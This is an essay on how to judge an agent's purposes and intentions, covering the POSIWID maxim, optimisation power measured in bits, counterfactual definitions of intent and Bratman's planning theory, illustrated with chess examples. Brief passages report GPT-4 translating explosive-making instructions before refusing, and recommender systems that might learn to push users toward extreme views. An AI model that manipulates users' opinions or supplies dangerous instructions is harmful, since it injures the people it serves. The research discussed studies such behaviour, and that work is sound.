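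Beer illustrated the maxim with examples from his own life. A car company moved spare parts between repair shops so slowly that his car developed new faults while it waited. He guessed that the company saw this as a system for tying up as little money as possible in parts, but to him it was a system for not supplying them. He also lived forty miles from a mainline station, and the train that took him there had no smoking carriage, so he concluded that the railway's purpose was to discourage him from travelling. He conceded that this might be absurd, but thought it showed how observers attribute purposes to systems. Harish Jose, writing in Quality Digest, makes the same point and adds that the observer also chooses where the system begins and ends.

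On this reading, the maxim has little to do with anybody's intentions. Nobody at the railway, for instance, had ever thought about Beer. Later users have made stronger claims with it. Anil Dash's *Systems* (2024) recommends starting from the assumption that a system's results are precisely what it was designed to produce, whether we like them or not. This is much riskier, because it treats the effects as evidence of what the designers intended.

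### Counting results in bits

The maxim treats everything a system does alike, whether it was hard to bring about or would have happened anyway. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, offered a graded measure that separates the two. It needs a ranking of the possible outcomes from worse to better, and a baseline that fixes how likely each outcome would be if nothing were aiming at any of them. The score of an outcome is then

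optimisation power = −log₂(share of outcomes, under the baseline, that rank at least as high as the one reached)

The unit is the bit, and each further bit means that the process has hit a target half the size.

Suppose that Ben wants to win, and that a player who picked legal moves at random would beat Ana once in 1,024 games. (The figure is invented, and the real chance would be much lower.) If we ignore draws again, only a win ranks as high as a win, so its share is 1/1,024. Since 1,024 is 2^10, Ben's win scores 10 bits. Every outcome ranks at least as high as a loss, so the share for a loss is 1 and each of his nine losses scores 0.

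We can also score the match as a whole. A random player would win at least one game in about one of every 103 ten-game matches, so Ben's record scores about 6.7 bits. This is less than 10 bits because the win could have come in any of the ten games.

Now suppose instead that Ben wanted to lose. The ranking is reversed, and a random player loses 1,023 times out of 1,024, so each of Ben's losses scores about 0.0014 bits. His losses are almost no achievement, since anybody can lose to Ana, and they give us almost no reason to think that he was aiming at them. The graded measure therefore improves on the maxim, which would infer that Ben's purpose was to lose because he regularly lost.

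The scores depend heavily on the baseline. If we replace random play with the ordinary play of someone rated 400 points below Ana, who would beat her in about one game in eleven, the score for Ben's win drops from 10 bits to about 3.5. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later review of such proposals, describes the baseline as our beliefs about what happens if we do nothing or take some default action. The default action for a chess player or an army is not obvious.

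A worse difficulty is that an observer who chooses the ranking after the event can make anything look purposeful. If Ben plays forty moves in a game and has thirty legal moves each time, we could declare that his aim was to play exactly those forty moves, and credit him with about 196 bits even if he chose them by rolling dice. *draft introduction to optimization* raises this worry about such measures and presents it as solvable.

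Yudkowsky's answer resembles Dennett's idea that a pattern is a shorter description. A statement of what a mind wants and how capable it is should shorten our description of everything else that happens by more than the statement's own length. Naming Ben's forty moves as his goal takes 196 bits and saves 196 bits, so we gain nothing. "Ben wants checkmate" is short and helps describe every game he plays. Yudkowsky also rules out aims where something simpler will do. We don't need to say that a coin that always lands heads wants to land heads, because "it always lands heads" is just as short. Talk of aims is useful when we can predict the outcome of a process but not the steps, as with a strong player's victory.

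One of Yudkowsky's readers pointed out that a score in bits measures only how surprising a result would be if nothing were aiming at it. We also need to know how likely the result would be if something were. Suppose Ana's opponent sits behind a curtain and is either a random mover or an engine that loses to her once in a thousand games. The opponent wins one game and loses nine. This result scores 6.7 bits against the random baseline, but it is overwhelming evidence for the random mover, because the engine would almost never lose nine games out of ten.

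So we have to propose an aim before we can measure how well some results fit it. A score of 0 does not mean that the aim was absent.

### Searching for what is not there

If an agent's purpose is simply the result of its behaviour, the agent can never fail to achieve it. Philosophers noticed a form of this problem soon after the 1943 paper by Rosenblueth and colleagues. By 1950 the paper was influential enough for Richard Taylor to criticise it at length in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, and Israel Scheffler took up the difficulty again in 1959. The paper had defined a goal through a relation to another object and had required signals from that object. But people also search for things that are not there, which is plainly purposeful, and an absent object cannot send signals.

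Alchemists, for example, spent centuries looking for the philosopher's stone, a substance that would turn base metals into gold. No such stone existed, so it could not send them signals, and they were never going to possess it. Their work produced a fair amount of chemistry and some cases of mercury poisoning. If we judged their aims by results, we would have to say that they were aiming at these outcomes, and we could not explain why an alchemist who really produced the stone would stop work and celebrate.

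Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950) defended their approach in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*. The original paper describes purposeful behaviour as controlled by the difference between the object's present state and the final state that we interpret as its purpose, which helps because a final state need not exist yet, or ever. A thermostat set to 25 degrees in a house with a feeble boiler may never get the room above 18, but the gap between 18 and 25 still keeps the boiler running.

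Results alone don't show that the thermostat's target is 25. In that house, a thermostat set to 30 would also run the boiler all winter, and the two would behave identically as long as neither reached its target. To tell them apart, we would have to look at the dial or install a better boiler, and both go beyond recording results. Ben's nine losses raise the same problem, because a player who hoped to beat Ana and one who hoped only for a draw could have lost all nine in the same way.

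### Every war has a loser

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, applied the objection to Beer's maxim in April 2025. He began with obviously false claims that the maxim seems to imply, such as that the purpose of a cancer hospital is to cure two-thirds of its patients. The hospital's purpose is to cure as many patients as it can, and it doesn't cure them all because cancer is hard to cure.

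Alexander's most important argument for Ana and Ben is in a footnote. If results determine purposes, then every war that ends in victory was fought between an army meant to win and an army meant to lose. Half the armies in such wars must be of each kind. It would be an astonishing coincidence that they always meet in mixed pairs, and Alexander joked that nobody knows what would happen if two armies meant to win fought each other.

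The joke's point applies to contests in general. Exactly one player wins a decided game of chess, so under a results test no two people have ever both played to win such a game, and chess would not be a competition. The test also makes a player's purpose depend on the opponent. If Ana had had a fever and blundered her queen in every game, Ben could have won all ten with the same effort. It is hard to believe that her fever could change what he was trying to do.

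Considering only regular results does not help, because weaker players lose regularly. The score in bits does better, since it gives Ben's losses 0 and leaves open what he wanted. It could even show some effort in his losses if we recorded the results in more detail. Suppose a random mover holds out for fifty moves against Ana, or beats her, in one game out of 64. If we rank long losses above short ones, a loss after fifty moves scores 6 bits. But an observer who keeps refining the record this way will end up interpreting Ben's moves, which the results test was meant to avoid.

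The same confusion arises outside war and games. In *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*, his reply to readers, Alexander gives the example of San Francisco's homelessness policy. Some groups there build shelters, while others try to stop the police from forcing people into them. Each group mostly does what it claims to do, but their efforts partly cancel out and homelessness continues. Someone who treats all the groups as one system, and infers that its purpose is to preserve homelessness, mistakes the result of their conflicting efforts for their aim.

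### Buses and carbon dioxide

Alexander's other main objection is that the maxim doesn't distinguish a system's purpose from its side effects. New York's buses carry passengers, emit about four billion pounds of carbon dioxide, and crush ants. Ordinary speakers have no trouble saying which of these is the purpose, but the maxim gives no basis for choosing one.

In the follow-up, Alexander imagines a New York carbon dioxide department, which exists to emit as much of the gas as possible through a network of pipes. People sometimes ride motorcycles along the pipes, so the department and the bus system both move people and emit carbon dioxide, but they clearly have different purposes. A defender of judging purpose by results might reply that they move different numbers of people and emit different amounts of gas. Alexander answers that we would then have to list passengers, tonnes and ants whenever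 we mentioned the buses, though most people know what a bus is for without knowing these figures.

Alexander complains that people who use the maxim pick whichever effect they like least. One of his readers suggested that American courts and prisons lock up too many people, especially people of colour, because this suits somebody's purposes. Alexander had already found someone on Twitter who argued that the courts were lenient and that their purpose was therefore to get people raped and murdered. The two reached different conclusions about the same institutions mostly because they chose different effects. This is the same problem as choosing the ranking after the event.

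### What the defenders meant

Many readers thought Alexander had attacked a position nobody held. *One Click Wikipedia Test* accuses him of ignoring the maxim's use in systems thinking, which its encyclopedia entry explains. Others offered interpretations of the maxim, about nine by his count, some of them incompatible with one another.

The most popular interpretation was that the maxim concerns repeated failure that nobody corrects. If a system keeps missing its stated purpose and the people in charge leave it alone, we should consider whether it is succeeding at something else. One reader had in mind consultants like Beer, whose clients defend a failing system by repeating what it is supposed to do. He argued that once clients know the results and carry on, they have tacitly accepted them. He quoted a joke in which a man gets another cat from the shelter each time coyotes kill his outdoor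 cat, and his neighbour remarks that he is really just feeding shelter cats to coyotes.

This principle is much better than the slogan, and it handles the example of the war. An army that loses one war hasn't failed repeatedly, and its generals are usually desperate to correct whatever went wrong. Alexander agrees that hidden purposes are worth considering, but he objects that the slogan makes them the only explanation, when a system may also fail because its task is hard or its members want different things.

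Some defenders replied instead that systems have several purposes at once. A bus network may exist to move people, to keep certain neighbourhoods quiet and to stay within a budget, and we need all three to explain why it expands in one place and shrinks in another. This seems right, but a system can have many purposes without every effect being one of them, so the ants are still a counterexample to the maxim.

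Leah Libresco Sargeant borrowed a test from the doctrine of double effect, which is whether the system would happily switch to producing the good effect without the bad one if it could. She thought a cancer hospital would. Alexander liked the test but saw a difficulty in applying it to organisations. If a charity could help the poor just as well without paying its chief executive, the donors would agree to the change but the chief executive wouldn't. Philosophers and computer scientists have since based formal definitions of intended effects on similar questions, which cover what would happen in other circumstances as well as the actual results.

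### Iran's counter-intelligence

Charles Lehman argued that it is pointless to claim as a system's purpose something it constantly fails to do, a negative version of the maxim that is close to Beer's own remark. Alexander answered with the example of Iranian intelligence, which has repeatedly failed to stop Israel from infiltrating and attacking Iran's nuclear programme. He proposed a contest between two forecasters, only one of whom may assume that the agency's purpose is to prevent infiltration. That forecaster will expect the agency to question security staff and try to intercept Israeli communications, while the other has no reason to expect these rather than unrelated activities.

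Alexander wins this contest easily because his opponent has no hypothesis. A sceptic could suggest, as some of his readers did, that the agency mainly suppresses dissent at home and provides jobs for loyalists, and puts only as much effort into catching Israeli spies as it needs to keep its funding. His forecast and the sceptic's would then differ over what the agency does when catching spies conflicts with rewarding loyalists, and its record of failures would not show which is right. But even the sceptic's version usually includes catching spies among the agency's aims, since the interviews and wiretaps make no sense otherwise. An agency can therefore have a purpose it constantly fails to achieve, though the failure may be a reason to doubt that this purpose comes first.

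The hospital example supports the same conclusion. One reader maintained that the hospital was designed to cure 66% of its patients, given its money and staff. Alexander asks what would happen if the rate were about to reach 70% and someone proposed bringing it back to 66% by getting a recovering alcoholic doctor to relapse. The hospital would dismiss that person at once, but it would probably adopt a cheap and easy change that raised the rate. The aim of curing as many patients as possible predicts both reactions, and the aim of curing 66% predicts neither. Hospitals sometimes resist improvements, as surgeons long resisted washing their hands, but reluctance to change is different from aiming at 66%.

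An effect by itself can reveal little about the aim behind it. When the Biden administration stopped Nvidia from sending advanced chips to China, someone who looked only at the outcome might have supposed that Biden disliked Nvidia's chief executive, or wanted to save Chinese children from video games. We can dismiss these explanations because we know what officials announced, who lobbied them and what they worried about. Official statements are unreliable, as Beer warned, but Alexander is surely right that ignoring them leaves us with too many possible explanations.

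### Results as evidence

The test survives these objections if it treats results as evidence of a purpose rather than as the purpose itself. The strength of that evidence depends on what would have happened without the agent. Alexander illustrates this with an imaginary Affordable Housing Bureau in a country where rents keep rising. The bureau may well make housing slightly cheaper than it would otherwise be, while homeowners, environmentalists and investors push prices up by far more. It looks like a failure or a fraud if rents are compared with last year's, but it is doing what its name suggests if they are compared with what they would have been without it.

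A failure can also be evidence of an agent's aims, but only if the agent knows about it, has a reasonable way of doing better, and still changes nothing. The man with the cats meets these conditions, because he could keep the next one indoors. Even so, it is more likely that he doesn't care enough about his cats than that he wants to feed coyotes, so his inaction is better evidence that he lacks the aim he professes than that he intends the result.

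Ben, by contrast, knows that he keeps losing but cannot gain 400 rating points between one game and the next, so his failure to improve is not evidence that he wanted to lose.

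## Judging aims by what the agent would do if things were different

The changed-conditions test holds that having a goal consists in how an agent would act if conditions were different. The cancer hospital's aim of curing as many patients as possible, for example, showed in how it would react to proposals that nobody had made. By this test, Ben's nine losses matter much less than what he would have done in positions that never arose.

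### Persistence and plasticity

Philosophers of science identified two marks of goal-directed behaviour in the mid-twentieth century. R. B. Braithwaite wrote in 1947 about plasticity, a system's ability to reach the same end by different routes, and Kodaj's *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology* still builds on his concept. Ernest Nagel paired plasticity with persistence, the ability to keep pursuing the end despite disturbances. His example, retold in Okasha's *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022), is that the body keeps the water content of human blood at about 90%. Someone who drinks a litre of water soon passes most of it, and someone who has sweated heavily passes less and gets thirsty.

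Ben shows both marks if he switches his attack to the other side of the board when Ana blocks it, and keeps looking for chances after losing a pawn. A marble in a bowl also shows both, because it ends up at the bottom wherever we release it and comes back if we push it away. Nagel did not want to say that the marble has a goal, so he added a third requirement, orthogonality, which Okasha finds somewhat obscure. Roughly, the disturbance and the correction must be able to vary independently. They can't in the bowl, because the marble's distance from the bottom determines the force that brings it back.

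Biologists still use persistence and plasticity as marks of goal-directedness. *Mind Everywhere*, a recent framework for living things, lists both alongside abilities such as learning and sensing. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, also look at how behaviour ends. They expect an agent to recognise success and move on, to persist in a way that is sensitive to the goal, or to give up coherently. A player who fights on in a difficult position and resigns in a hopeless one would fit this description.

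Changing the conditions can also separate two results that normally occur together. In a 1973 example from Larry Wright, freshwater plankton move up and down during the day, which keeps both the light and the oxygen around them roughly constant. Watching them in a pond will never show which of the two is their goal. An experimenter with lamps can change the light without changing the oxygen, and Wright concluded that the plankton's goal is constant light, although the behaviour's benefit is a steady supply of oxygen. Okasha thinks the real benefit is more likely to be avoiding predators, but this doesn't affect the method.

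### A mouse on ice

The marble copes with disturbances, but it would roll downhill whatever the result, so it fails the test for agency in *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022). Roughly, the paper counts a system as an agent if it would change its policy, the rule for what it does in each situation, were its actions to have different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A profit-maximising firm does count, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to prices.

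In 2018, Laurent Orseau and colleagues proposed a precise version of Dennett's criterion, in which an agent is a system whose behaviour we can describe more briefly by naming an objective. Kenton and colleagues object that this definition depends only on what a system actually does, so a rock that blocks the pipe perfectly might count as an agent. The definition also doesn't help with a single yes-or-no choice, whose description is already as short as it can be.

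Their own small example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can choose to go left or right, but there is ice, and it goes where it chose only 75% of the time. Otherwise it slips the opposite way. The cheese is in the right-hand square 90% of the time and in the left-hand one 10% of the time. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

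and if it chooses left, 0.30. The same sum gives its chances when an experimenter changes the ice, the cheese or both.

| The mouse goes where it chose | The cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Chance of cheese if it chooses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of the time | 90% of the time | 70% | 30% |
| 75% of the time | 10% of the time | 30% | 70% |
| 25% of the time | 90% of the time | 30% | 70% |
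| 25% of the time | 10% of the time | 70% | 30% |

A mouse that wants the cheese and has learned the conditions in each row should choose right in the first and last rows and left in the other two. In the third row it should head away from the cheese, because it will probably slip in the opposite direction. Someone who saw only the third-row trials might think the mouse was avoiding cheese.

Kenton and colleagues represent the example as a diagram with two layers. In the lower layer, one arrow runs from the mouse's choice to its position and another from its position to the cheese it gets. The upper layer contains the rule that determines each of these, namely the mouse's rule for choosing, the slipperiness of the ice and the placing of the cheese. To find the arrows in this layer, an experimenter changes one rule, holds another fixed and checks whether the third changes. If the mouse chooses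 differently once the cheese has moved, an arrow runs from the placing of the cheese to the mouse's rule for choosing. This arrow runs from the rule for a later step to the rule for an earlier one, which is the sign of an agent.

Two more experiments show what the mouse wants as an end in itself. In the first, we give out the cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up. A mouse that wants only cheese will stop responding to how slippery the ice is, which shows that it cared about its position only as a means of getting cheese. In the second, we carry the mouse to a random square regardless of what it chooses. If its choices still depended on where the cheese was, we would need some explanation other than that it was trying to get there.

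The mouse must be able to find out about each change, for instance over many trials. If we moved the cheese once, in secret, even a very hungry mouse would go the wrong way.

We can test Ana and Ben in a similar way. Suppose that before an eleventh game the organisers announce that whoever gets checkmated will score the point. If both players want the point, they will expose their kings to attack and try not to give checkmate. If they do, both have the goal of winning, though only one will succeed. The results test ruled this out, since it implied that in every war one army is meant to lose.

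### What a move is for

We can know that Ben wants to win without knowing what he meant to achieve with a particular move. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) propose, roughly, that someone intends an outcome of an action if he would not have acted that way had the action made no difference to the outcome. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) revised this definition in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. To a first approximation, an agent intends an outcome of its action when another action would be just as good for the agent if that action were certain to cause the same outcome.

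The simplest example is Alice, who waters her plants. If the plants were certain to grow anyway, she would be just as happy to stay indoors, so she waters them intending to make them grow. In a second example, a man burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy a neighbour's car. He would leave the garage alone if that also got him the money, so he intends to get the money. But he would still want the fire if leaving the garage alone also destroyed the car, so he does not intend to destroy it. A similar test would distinguish the purpose of New York's buses from the carbon dioxide they emit.

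Suppose that in the eighth game Ben moves his queen to attack Ana's undefended knight, and sees that this leaves one of his own pawns unprotected. If a quiet king move were also certain to win the knight, that move would be as good for him as the queen move, or better, so he intends to win the knight. If the king move were certain only to leave the pawn unprotected, he would still prefer to move the queen, so exposing the pawn is a foreseen side effect.

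This does not yet show that he is playing to win, since a player throwing the match might take the knight to look convincing. We have to ask the same question about the result of the game. Suppose a win is worth 1 to Ben and a loss 0, and the effort of playing a game subtracts 0.02. With a 9% chance of winning, playing is worth 0.09 − 0.02 = 0.07 to him, and resigning on the first move is worth 0. If resigning somehow gave him the point in exactly the games he would have won by playing, resigning would be worth 0.09 and he would do that instead. So he plays in order to win. Resigning already guarantees a loss, and he still prefers to play, so he does not intend to lose, even in the nine games he loses.

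Now suppose Ana's father is paying Ben to lose, so that a loss is worth 1 to him and a win 0. If Ben plays honestly, he will lose 91% of the time, so honest play is worth 0.91 (ignoring effort). Throwing the game guarantees the money, but shame reduces its value by, say, 0.02, to 0.98. If honest play were also certain to lose, it would be worth 1, and he would have no reason to throw the game. By the definition, then, this Ben throws the game in order to lose and the earlier Ben does not, even though their score sheets could be identical.

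Ward and colleagues discuss a robot surgeon in much the same position as the honest Ben. The patient will certainly die without an operation and probably die with one. If the patient dies, the operation may have caused the death, but the surgeon did not intend it.

The two definitions differ over the games that Ben loses. For Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, an agent who acts to affect something intends the best outcome he thinks possible, so Ben intends to win all ten games. They concede that "hopes" often sounds better than "intends" when success is unlikely, as with a lottery ticket or an operation that has a 30% chance of curing a cancer. Ward and colleagues define which outcomes an agent intentionally causes, so under their full definition Ben intentionally causes only his one win. He plays the other nine games for the same reason, but he causes no win in them.

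Imagine a video app that gains whenever its user keeps watching, and gains most when the user falls asleep with the app running, which it cannot cause. Under the older definition, the app counts as intending the user to watch only when the user falls asleep, because that is the best possible outcome. Ward and colleagues wanted the app to count as having this intention only when the user stays awake, so they tightened the definition to require that the agent's choice make the difference in the circumstances that actually hold.

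### Several reasons at once

Many people would not enjoy a game of chess they were certain to win. If Ben wants to earn his win, being guaranteed one for shuffling his king about would not be just as good, so the simple definition seems to imply that he does not intend to win.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner address this problem with an example in which Louis plants a bomb at a table where Rufus and Sibella are having lunch. Each death is worth 50 to him, jail is worth −200, and he has a one in ten chance of going to jail, so planting the bomb is worth 100 − 20 = 80. If Rufus were certain to die anyway, doing nothing would be worth only 50, so Louis would still plant it. The same is true of Sibella, so he seems to intend neither death when each is considered separately. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner instead look for the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would remove his reason to act.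 If both deaths were certain, doing nothing would be worth 100 and Louis would not plant the bomb, so he intends both. If Rufus's death were worth 100 and Sibella's nothing, guaranteeing Rufus's death would be enough to stop him, and Sibella's would be a side effect. In the same way, Ben intends both to win and to have the satisfaction of earning it.

The aims we attribute to an agent depend on which alternatives we compare. In another example from the paper, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative is not working, he takes the job both for the money and to impress her. If the alternative is a second job that pays the same and would please his parents, he takes the first job only to impress her. This seems reasonable, because people also explain their choices differently depending on what someone thinks they should have done instead.

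The verdict can also depend on how finely we describe the events, which is harder to accept. Suppose someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where it will hit a man and stop before it reaches five others. The person intends only to hit the man if our model treats the hit and his death as separate events, but intends his death if the model treats them as one. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this, and think the single-event model is appropriate when the person cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him.

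These definitions also leave out part of what lawyers call intention. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) distinguishes direct intent from oblique intent, which covers the almost certain side effects of what someone directly intends. A man who bombs a plane for a purpose other than killing the people on board, knowing that they will almost certainly die, intends their deaths only obliquely. The counterfactual definitions do not count him as intending them. This limits the definitions' scope without making them wrong, but a court that used them alone would be too lenient.

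### Trying the test on machines

Ward and colleagues also give a version of their definition that can be applied without knowing what the agent wants or believes. We fix an outcome in advance and see whether the agent changes its behaviour. The full definition uses the smallest set of outcomes that changes the behaviour when fixed. They applied it to programs that play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through obstacles to collect a coin. One program had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right-hand end, and another had trained with coins in many places. In the first program's training levels, both would have run right and collected the coin. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the first program, it ignored the coin and still ran to the end, so getting the coin had not been enough of a reason for what it did. The second program collected the coin and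 no longer ran to the end.

They also tested GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. They instructed it to make the user say "banana", and it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user said "banana" unprompted, but continued when the user said "apple". By their criterion, GPT-4 intended to make the user say "banana" but not "apple".

In another trial, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Read literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. But the added sentence also named the explosive, and GPT-4 may not have recognised what it was translating until then. Or it may have recognised the instructions from the start and given more weight to avoiding harm once the user mentioned the explosive openly. Ward and colleagues leave both possibilities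 open. The difficulty is a general one, because changing the conditions may also change what the agent believes or wants.

Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose a broader examination for AI systems, the Functional Intentionality Test. An evaluator gives the system tasks, disturbs it while it works, and scores it from 0 to 4 on five qualities:

- Purpose: does it keep to its goal through distractions, ambiguous instructions and attempts to redirect it?
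- Foresight: does it anticipate the consequences of its actions, including delayed ones?
- Volition: does it start subtasks or use tools without being told to?
- Temporal commitment: does it return to a long task after interruptions, and cope with noise?
- Coherence: do its actions fit its goals and the explanations it gives?

The average of the five scores places the system on one of five levels, from level 0 (below 1) to level 4 (3.6 or more). Chiappetta and Mahari estimate that an imaginary assistant that drafts and revises contracts with little supervision would average about 3.0, which is level 3. At that level, they would require a lawyer to approve its key clauses. They trace the five qualities to philosophy and American case law, but the legal sources they cite are a model penal code, a treatise on torts and law articles rather than decided cases.

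Nobody has validated the test yet, as its authors acknowledge. The equal weighting also looks doubtful, because a system that scored 4 on everything else and 0 on volition would average 3.2 and reach level 3 without starting anything on its own. The test also measures how far a system behaves like something with intentions, rather than what it intends. Ben might well score the same whether he was trying to win the match or trying to lose it.

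### Thermostats and their designers

A thermostat switches the heating on when the room gets cold and off when it gets warm, even if someone opens a window. It therefore seems to pass the changed-conditions test, and Tugby, in *Teleology*, thinks thermostats are arguably goal-directed systems. Anyone who finds it absurd to attribute goals to a thermostat will want a stricter test.

Kenton and colleagues distinguish a change in the circumstances from a change in what an action does. Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will keep switching it on as the room gets colder. It never adapts to the new effect of its action, so by itself it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known that the heater would cool the room. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it does count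 as an agent.

They say much the same about programs that learn by trial and error. Training in a different environment would have produced a different policy, but the policy usually stays fixed once training ends. They therefore count the training process as an agent, but generally not the finished program. A chess engine of this kind would keep giving checkmate after the organisers had reversed the rule, until somebody retrained it. This conflicts with Dennett's view that the engine itself is trying to win. The reasoning may also count too many things as agents, because natural selection is a creation process too, and a species can adapt over many generations to changes that no member could notice.

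Still, knowing where the adaptation happens can be useful. Some designers worried that recommender systems would learn to push users towards extreme views, because this would make them more predictable and so easier to please. Tom Everitt and colleagues suggested rewarding such a system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of for real clicks, so that it would gain nothing by changing the user's mind. Kenton and colleagues point out that engineers would probably build that model from data on past users. If people began to react differently to what they saw, the model would change and so would the recommendations. The arrangement as a whole would then adapt to how it can influence people, although a diagram of a single recommendation would not show this.

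Language models are a harder case because they can adapt without further training. GPT-4 changed its behaviour mid-conversation after the user said "banana". Ward and colleagues take this as a reason to ascribe intentions to the model itself, though they say it only approximates the robust agent their theory requires.

### Experiments that nobody can run

If an agent's aim consists in what the agent would have done had things been different, it may seem that we can hardly ever find out what the aim was. Nobody can replay Ben's eighth game with Ana's knight on another square to see what he does, or rerun most wars, crimes and government policies under different conditions.

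One reply is that what makes a claim true differs from how we find out whether it is true. Okasha criticises Nagel for confusing the two. Because we cannot observe internal programs, Nagel rejected the view that they make processes goal-directed. Okasha answers that this is no objection to a view about what goal-directedness is. The reply works equally well here, because it can be true that Ben would have taken the knight on another square even if nobody can check. But it does not help a disciplinary committee, which has to find out whether that is true.

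Simulation helps more where it is available. *Towards Responsible AI*, the thesis of Cano Córdoba (2025), sets out a method for judging whether a self-driving car that hit a pedestrian acted as if it meant to, and *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (2023) works through an example. The method uses two numbers. The scope of agency is how much the car's choices could have changed the chance of a collision. The intention quotient is how close the car came to doing whatever made a collision most likely. In the example, the scope of agency was below the threshold of 0.5, so there was too little evidence either way. The program then generated variations of the scene, making the road more or less slippery and removing the obstacle to visibility, and examined what the car would do in each.

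The scope of agency also explains why Ben's results are such poor evidence. His chance of winning a game is about 0 if he plays as badly as possible and about 0.09 if he plays his best. His choices can therefore change it by only about 0.09, far below the threshold.

For people, we usually have to rely on similar occasions. If Ben has taken undefended knights in dozens of other games, he would probably have taken this one. But we are assuming that he wanted the same thing in this game as in the others, and he may have wanted to win those but not this one.

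### Preferences and mistakes

The definitions also seem to assume what we are trying to discover. To decide whether another action would have been "just as good" for Ben, we need a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number according to how much he prefers it. In the examples above, we stipulated that he valued winning or the money. If we already know what he values, we hardly need the definitions to work out his aim.

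The version that looks only at behaviour is meant to avoid this, since the observer fixes an outcome and watches for a change in behaviour. Ward and colleagues prove that it agrees with the version based on the agent's own beliefs and preferences, but only when the agent chooses the best policy under every possible change and never switches policy unless it gains by doing so. Kenton and colleagues make similar assumptions when they prove that their experiments identify agents correctly.

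Ben meets neither condition, and neither does any other chess player. He overlooks good moves, and he sometimes changes his plan for no particular reason. If he fails to adapt when the position changes, he may not want to win, or he may want to win but not see how. Dennett's method had the same problem with Ben's lost rook.

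## Judging intentions by inner states and by the agent's own account

The difference between overlooking a good move and wanting to lose seems to be in Ben's head. On the inner-state test, his moves are evidence of his intention but do not constitute it. Anscombe distrusted such inner states, but she too thought that an agent knows something about his actions that a spectator has to find out. An investigator could therefore try to examine Ben's inner states or ask him.

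### Reasons as causes

In 1963 Davidson proposed that a person acts for a reason when two mental states of that person cause the action. One is a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind, such as wanting to do whatever saves the rook. The other is the belief that this action is of that kind. Davidson called the pair a primary reason. The lecture notes *Davidson’s “Actions, Reasons, and Causes”* connect this to intention through the view, accepted by many philosophers, that doing something intentionally is the same as doing it for a reason.

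Davidson insisted that a reason explains an action only if it causes it, because someone can have a reason to do something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. Suppose Ana's father has offered Ben money to lose, Ben wants the money, and he loses the eighth game. He had a reason to lose, but he may still have tried his hardest against a stronger player. On Davidson's theory, he threw the game only if his wish for the money caused him to play as he did.

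Davidson himself found a problem with this. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens and the other man falls. The climber's desire and belief gave him a reason to loosen his grip and also caused it to loosen, yet he did not let go intentionally. Similarly, the thought of the money might upset Ben so much that he forgets his clock and loses on time. He would have lost because he wanted to lose, but not on purpose.

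Davidson concluded that the states must cause the action by the right sort of route, but he despaired of saying what that route was. A common repair is to require that the states also guide the action as it happens. A climber who meant to drop his companion would have opened his hand wider if the rope had caught on his glove, whereas the nervous climber's fingers were not adjusting to anything. This requirement is plausible, but it makes the inner-state test depend on the changed-conditions test, because a state now counts as the right kind partly by virtue of what it would have made the agent do if something had gone wrong.

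### Intentions as plans

Davidson's early theory explained intentions in terms of desires and beliefs. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, argued that this leaves out planning. People often settle in advance what they will do, sometimes when two options attract them equally. Ben may like the queen's pawn and king's pawn openings equally well, and decide on Monday to play the queen's pawn on Saturday. He has then stopped deliberating, even if he likes the queen's pawn no better than before.

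On Bratman's theory, an intention is a distinct state of mind with several functions. If Ben intends to play on Saturday morning, the question of whether to play is settled, and he can get on with other things. He then starts thinking about how to carry out his intention, including which variations to study and whose book to borrow. The intention also rules out conflicting options, so he can't sensibly plan to be at his sister's wedding that morning too, however much he would like to be at both.

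Bratman used this last job to distinguish intentions from desires. He could reasonably want both to play basketball and to finish his paper today, even knowing he had no time for both, but it would be irrational to intend both. He called a set of intentions weakly consistent if they could all fit into one plan without contradiction, and strongly consistent if that plan also fits what the person believes. Ben's intentions to finish a game in another town at eleven and to eat lunch at home at noon are weakly consistent. If he knows that the train takes three hours, they are not strongly consistent, and he should give one up. Intentions should be strongly consistent because people make plans mainly to coordinate with their later selves and with other people, and plans that cannot all succeed are no good for this.

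The theory suggests that if Ben has settled on losing, he probably spent part of the week working out how to lose without attracting attention, and he won't have bet on himself. If he merely wants the money and is still undecided, he has had no need to work that out. His notebooks and messages from that week could therefore be more informative than the games, although a careful cheat would also prepare some openings for show.

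People can act intentionally without a plan made in advance, as when they wave to a friend without having thought about it. Bratman also argued that people can do something intentionally without intending to do it, using the example of a video game in which a player cannot hit both of two targets.

### A machine that only looks things up

Davidson and Bratman both require an agent to have certain inner states. A follower of Dennett may ask why these should matter if the behaviour is right. Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine meant to show why.

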